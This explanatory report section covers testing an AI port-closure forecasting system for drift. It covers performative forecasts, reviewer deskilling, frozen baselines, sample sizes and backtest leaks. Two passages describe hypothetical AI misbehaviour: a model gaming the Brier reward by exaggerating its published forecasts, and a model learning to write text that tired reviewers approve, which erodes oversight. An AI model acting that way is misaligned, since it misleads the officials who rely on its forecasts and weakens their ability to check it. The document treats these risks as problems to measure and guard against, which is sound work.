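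A stable forecast can be perfectly accurate and still do harm. Of the 20 ships that stay away, 10 do so only because of the forecast. If the ministry wants to keep the port busy, it would do better to publish nothing, but it could not learn this from its accuracy record.

A stable forecast may not have the best Brier score either. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a port's chance of closing is $0.6 + 0.2p$ when the ministry publishes a probability of $p$. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the chance is then 75%, and its expected Brier score is 0.188. If the ministry publishes 83%, the chance rises to about 77%. That forecast is too high, yet its expected score is slightly better, at 0.183, because closures have become more predictable.

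The Brier score is a proper score only if the forecast can't influence the event. A model that learned from live, published forecasts could earn a higher reward by exaggerating. Training on past questions, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids this because the model's answers can't change past outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable forecast and the best-scoring one are close together when a forecast has only a small effect on the outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with larger effects, the only stable forecast can be the one with the highest expected loss, even when retraining reliably leads to it.

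The ministry can measure how much its forecasts influence ships by withholding some of them at random. Suppose it forecasts that 16 ships will avoid each port in a group, but publishes the forecasts for only a random half of the ports. If an average of 18 ships avoid each port with a published forecast and 10 avoid each of the others, publication added 8 ships per port, or 0.5 for each ship forecast. Without the unpublished group, the ministry might mistake ships that stayed away because of the forecasts for evidence that the forecasts were right.

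### Reviewers who change with the model

Reviewers' judgements can also change as they work with a model. In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*) found that interacting with biased AI systems made people's judgements more biased. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people. Glickman and Sharot attribute this both to the systems' tendency to amplify bias and to the way people perceive AI.

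The same process could affect port experts, although these experiments did not involve forecasts. Suppose the experts overestimate the risk of closure by 5 percentage points, and a model trained on their forecasts overestimates it by 7.5. If reading the model's forecasts moves the experts 40% of the way towards it, their bias rises to 6 points. If the same proportions hold in later rounds, it rises to 7.2 and then 8.6. If developers had instead trained the model on outcomes and removed its bias, the same influence would cut the experts' bias from 5 points to 3 and then to 1.8.

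People don't absorb everything an AI system gives them. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who had the right answer usually kept it after seeing wrong advice, and the overconfident assistant in Schoenegger and colleagues' study still made forecasters more accurate. But both studies measured answers that people gave with the AI's help, and neither tested whether using the AI changed how people judged later questions without it.

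Reviewers may also lose skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and lose track of the situation, so they are poorly prepared when they need to intervene.

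Applied to the ministry, the argument is that a reviewer who used to research each port herself now reads the model's summary and gets less practice at weighing evidence. As she approves dozens of forecasts a week, her attention fades, and she starts to accept fluent explanations without checking them. If the developer then trains the model on her approvals, the model learns to write text that tired reviewers accept, which makes its output harder to review.

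Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a possibility and report no new experiments. Their evidence includes studies of lost skill and overreliance, along with developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention. They also discuss the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines. Their main reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an AI agent asks for permission to act while a long plan is already under way. That reply is less persuasive for forecasts, because a reviewer usually has a finished document and time to read it, although she would still be affected by the loss of practice.

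Several of their proposed remedies suit forecasting:

- **Recording a view first.** The reviewer writes down her own forecast before she sees the model's. This protects her from anchoring on its number.
- **Planted errors.** The ministry puts known mistakes, such as a wrong date for a strike, into some drafts and counts how many she catches. It has to remove them before publication.
- **Unaided practice.** She regularly forecasts some questions without the model at all.
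- **Review times.** If she spends less and less time on each forecast but approves as many as before, she may have stopped checking.

None of these measures is perfect. Twenty planted errors per quarter would reveal only a large decline, since even a fall from 16 caught to 10 could conceivably be chance. A reviewer who knows that the ministry times her can leave the document open longer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge staff.

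### Setting up the test

A drift test needs something that stays fixed while the model, the reviewers and the world all change. The ministry can set one up in four steps:

1. **Freeze a version of the system.** It keeps a copy of the model, the prompt and the filtering rules, and never updates them. A company can withdraw a commercial model, so a downloadable one is safer for this purpose.
2. **Leave a random share of outputs unreviewed.** The choice has to be random, because reviewers would otherwise skip the easy cases. The ministry can keep these outputs internal if publishing them would be risky.
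3. **Collect experts' forecasts before they see the model's.** It stores these where the model's search engine can't find them.
4. **Score every version on the same new questions.** The frozen system, the current system, the reviewed forecasts and the experts' own forecasts all address events that have not yet happened.

If the current system scores worse than the frozen one, the updates have made it worse. If the reviewed forecasts score worse than the current system's originals, the reviewers are making the forecasts worse. The unreviewed group shows how the system performs when reviewers have influenced neither the forecast nor the response to it.

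The frozen system also helps the ministry judge its experts. Suppose their Brier score rises from 0.17 in the first year to 0.20 in the third, while the frozen system's rises from 0.16 to 0.17. The questions have probably become about 0.01 harder, and the other 0.02 suggests that the experts have become less accurate. This assumes that the frozen system has not become outdated. If its training data ends before a new port opens, it may do badly on that port even if questions about it are no harder. Giving both systems the same recent documents reduces this problem, but it tests only the models and prompts, not the search, so the ministry should also run a comparison in which each system does its own search.

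Experts who never use the model would be a better control group for measuring lost skill. The ministry could randomly assign half of its experts to work without the model for a year, then have everyone forecast the same questions unaided. Comparing the two groups could separate the model's effect from changes in the questions.

### How many questions the test needs

Because both versions answer the same questions, much of the luck in the outcomes cancels out. For each question, the ministry subtracts one version's Brier score from the other's, then averages the differences. Write $s$ for the standard deviation of these differences and $d$ for the average change it wants to detect. The number of independent questions it needs is about

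$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size $d$. The table assumes that $s$ is 0.15 and that the ministry resolves 360 questions a year, one a month for each of 30 ports.

| Change in Brier score | Questions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,760 | almost 5 years |
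| 0.02 | about 440 | 15 months |
| 0.03 | about 200 | 7 months |
| 0.05 | about 70 | under 3 months |

A change of 0.02 is about as large as the whole improvement Turtel and colleagues got by training GPT-OSS-120B on outcomes with the Brier reward. The ministry could lose an improvement of that size and be unable to confirm the loss for more than a year.

Storms and national strikes make the wait longer because they affect many ports at once. If the differences for ports in the same month have a correlation of 0.1, the ministry needs $1 + 29 \times 0.1 = 3.9$ times as many questions. Detecting a change of 0.03 would then take about 780 questions, or a little over two years. Questions about different subjects, such as port fees or new shipping routes, would add more information than questions about another 30 ports in the same storm.

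Similar versions take fewer questions to compare. If an update leaves most forecasts almost unchanged, $s$ might be 0.05, and 200 questions would be enough to detect a change of 0.01. The ministry can estimate $s$ from its first 50 or so questions. If it instead compared this year's average score with last year's on different questions, it would need about 9,800 questions in each year to detect the same change, assuming individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25.

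The ministry should also decide in advance when it will look at the results. If it ran a separate test every month at the 5% level, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no drift. A test that finds no significant change doesn't prove that nothing changed. Even if the average difference over 200 questions were zero, a true loss of 0.02 would still be possible.

### Why old questions are a poor shortcut

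Running both versions on questions that have already resolved would give hundreds of results in an afternoon. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* explains how such backtests can go wrong.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a backtest reveals its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer has to be no. At least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers because they had resolved early. A test should therefore include only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

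Search engines can also reveal later events, even when a search is limited to older pages. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, the results were about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021. One result had the wrong date. Another was old, but the search engine had probably ranked it highly because of what happened later. A date filter can't correct the ranking, so the ministry should save the documents it collects each day if it wants to replay old forecasts.

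A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the date of a November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt said that its knowledge extended to that month. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting. The researchers recommend using only events from several months after the stated cutoff or, more strictly, from after the model's release.

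These leaks are especially misleading in a drift test because they favour the newer version. The current model's training data may include last year's port closures, while the frozen model's does not. The current model could then score higher on the backtest by reproducing those outcomes, even if it has become worse at forecasting.

Copying human forecasts, such as prediction-market prices, can hide a system's drift in a similar way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests openly giving the system the market's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. The ministry could do the same with its experts' forecasts, but only in a separate test, because the main test needs independent answers.

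Even with new questions, if one national strike decides most of the year's outcomes, a version that happened to forecast the strike with certainty will score better than one with more cautious forecasts. The ministry should therefore compare versions over several periods with different major events.

An average Brier score can also hide the failures the ministry cares about most. For example, a test might have 50 questions with a 50% chance of a closure and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gets every rare-closure question exactly right but answers 50% to the others scores 0.125. One who always answers 5% to the rare-closure questions but averages 0.15 on the others scores about 0.099, which looks better because lower scores are better. If the stated objective is to miss few closures, the ministry should score rare events separately and count the misses.

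### Signals and scenarios

For signals, the ministry can run the frozen filter beside the current one and have analysts judge the items that only one of them passed, along with a random sample of items that both rejected. The analysts should not know which filter passed which items.

Scenarios for 2050 can only be judged by ratings for now, and the raters' standards may shift. The ministry can check this by keeping 40 scenarios from the first year and mixing a few into each later batch, without their dates or original ratings. Suppose the average plausibility rating starts at 3.2 and rises to 3.7 for new scenarios, but also to 3.6 for the old ones. The old texts have not changed, so most of the apparent improvement comes from a shift in the raters' standards. The raters may have grown used to the model's style.
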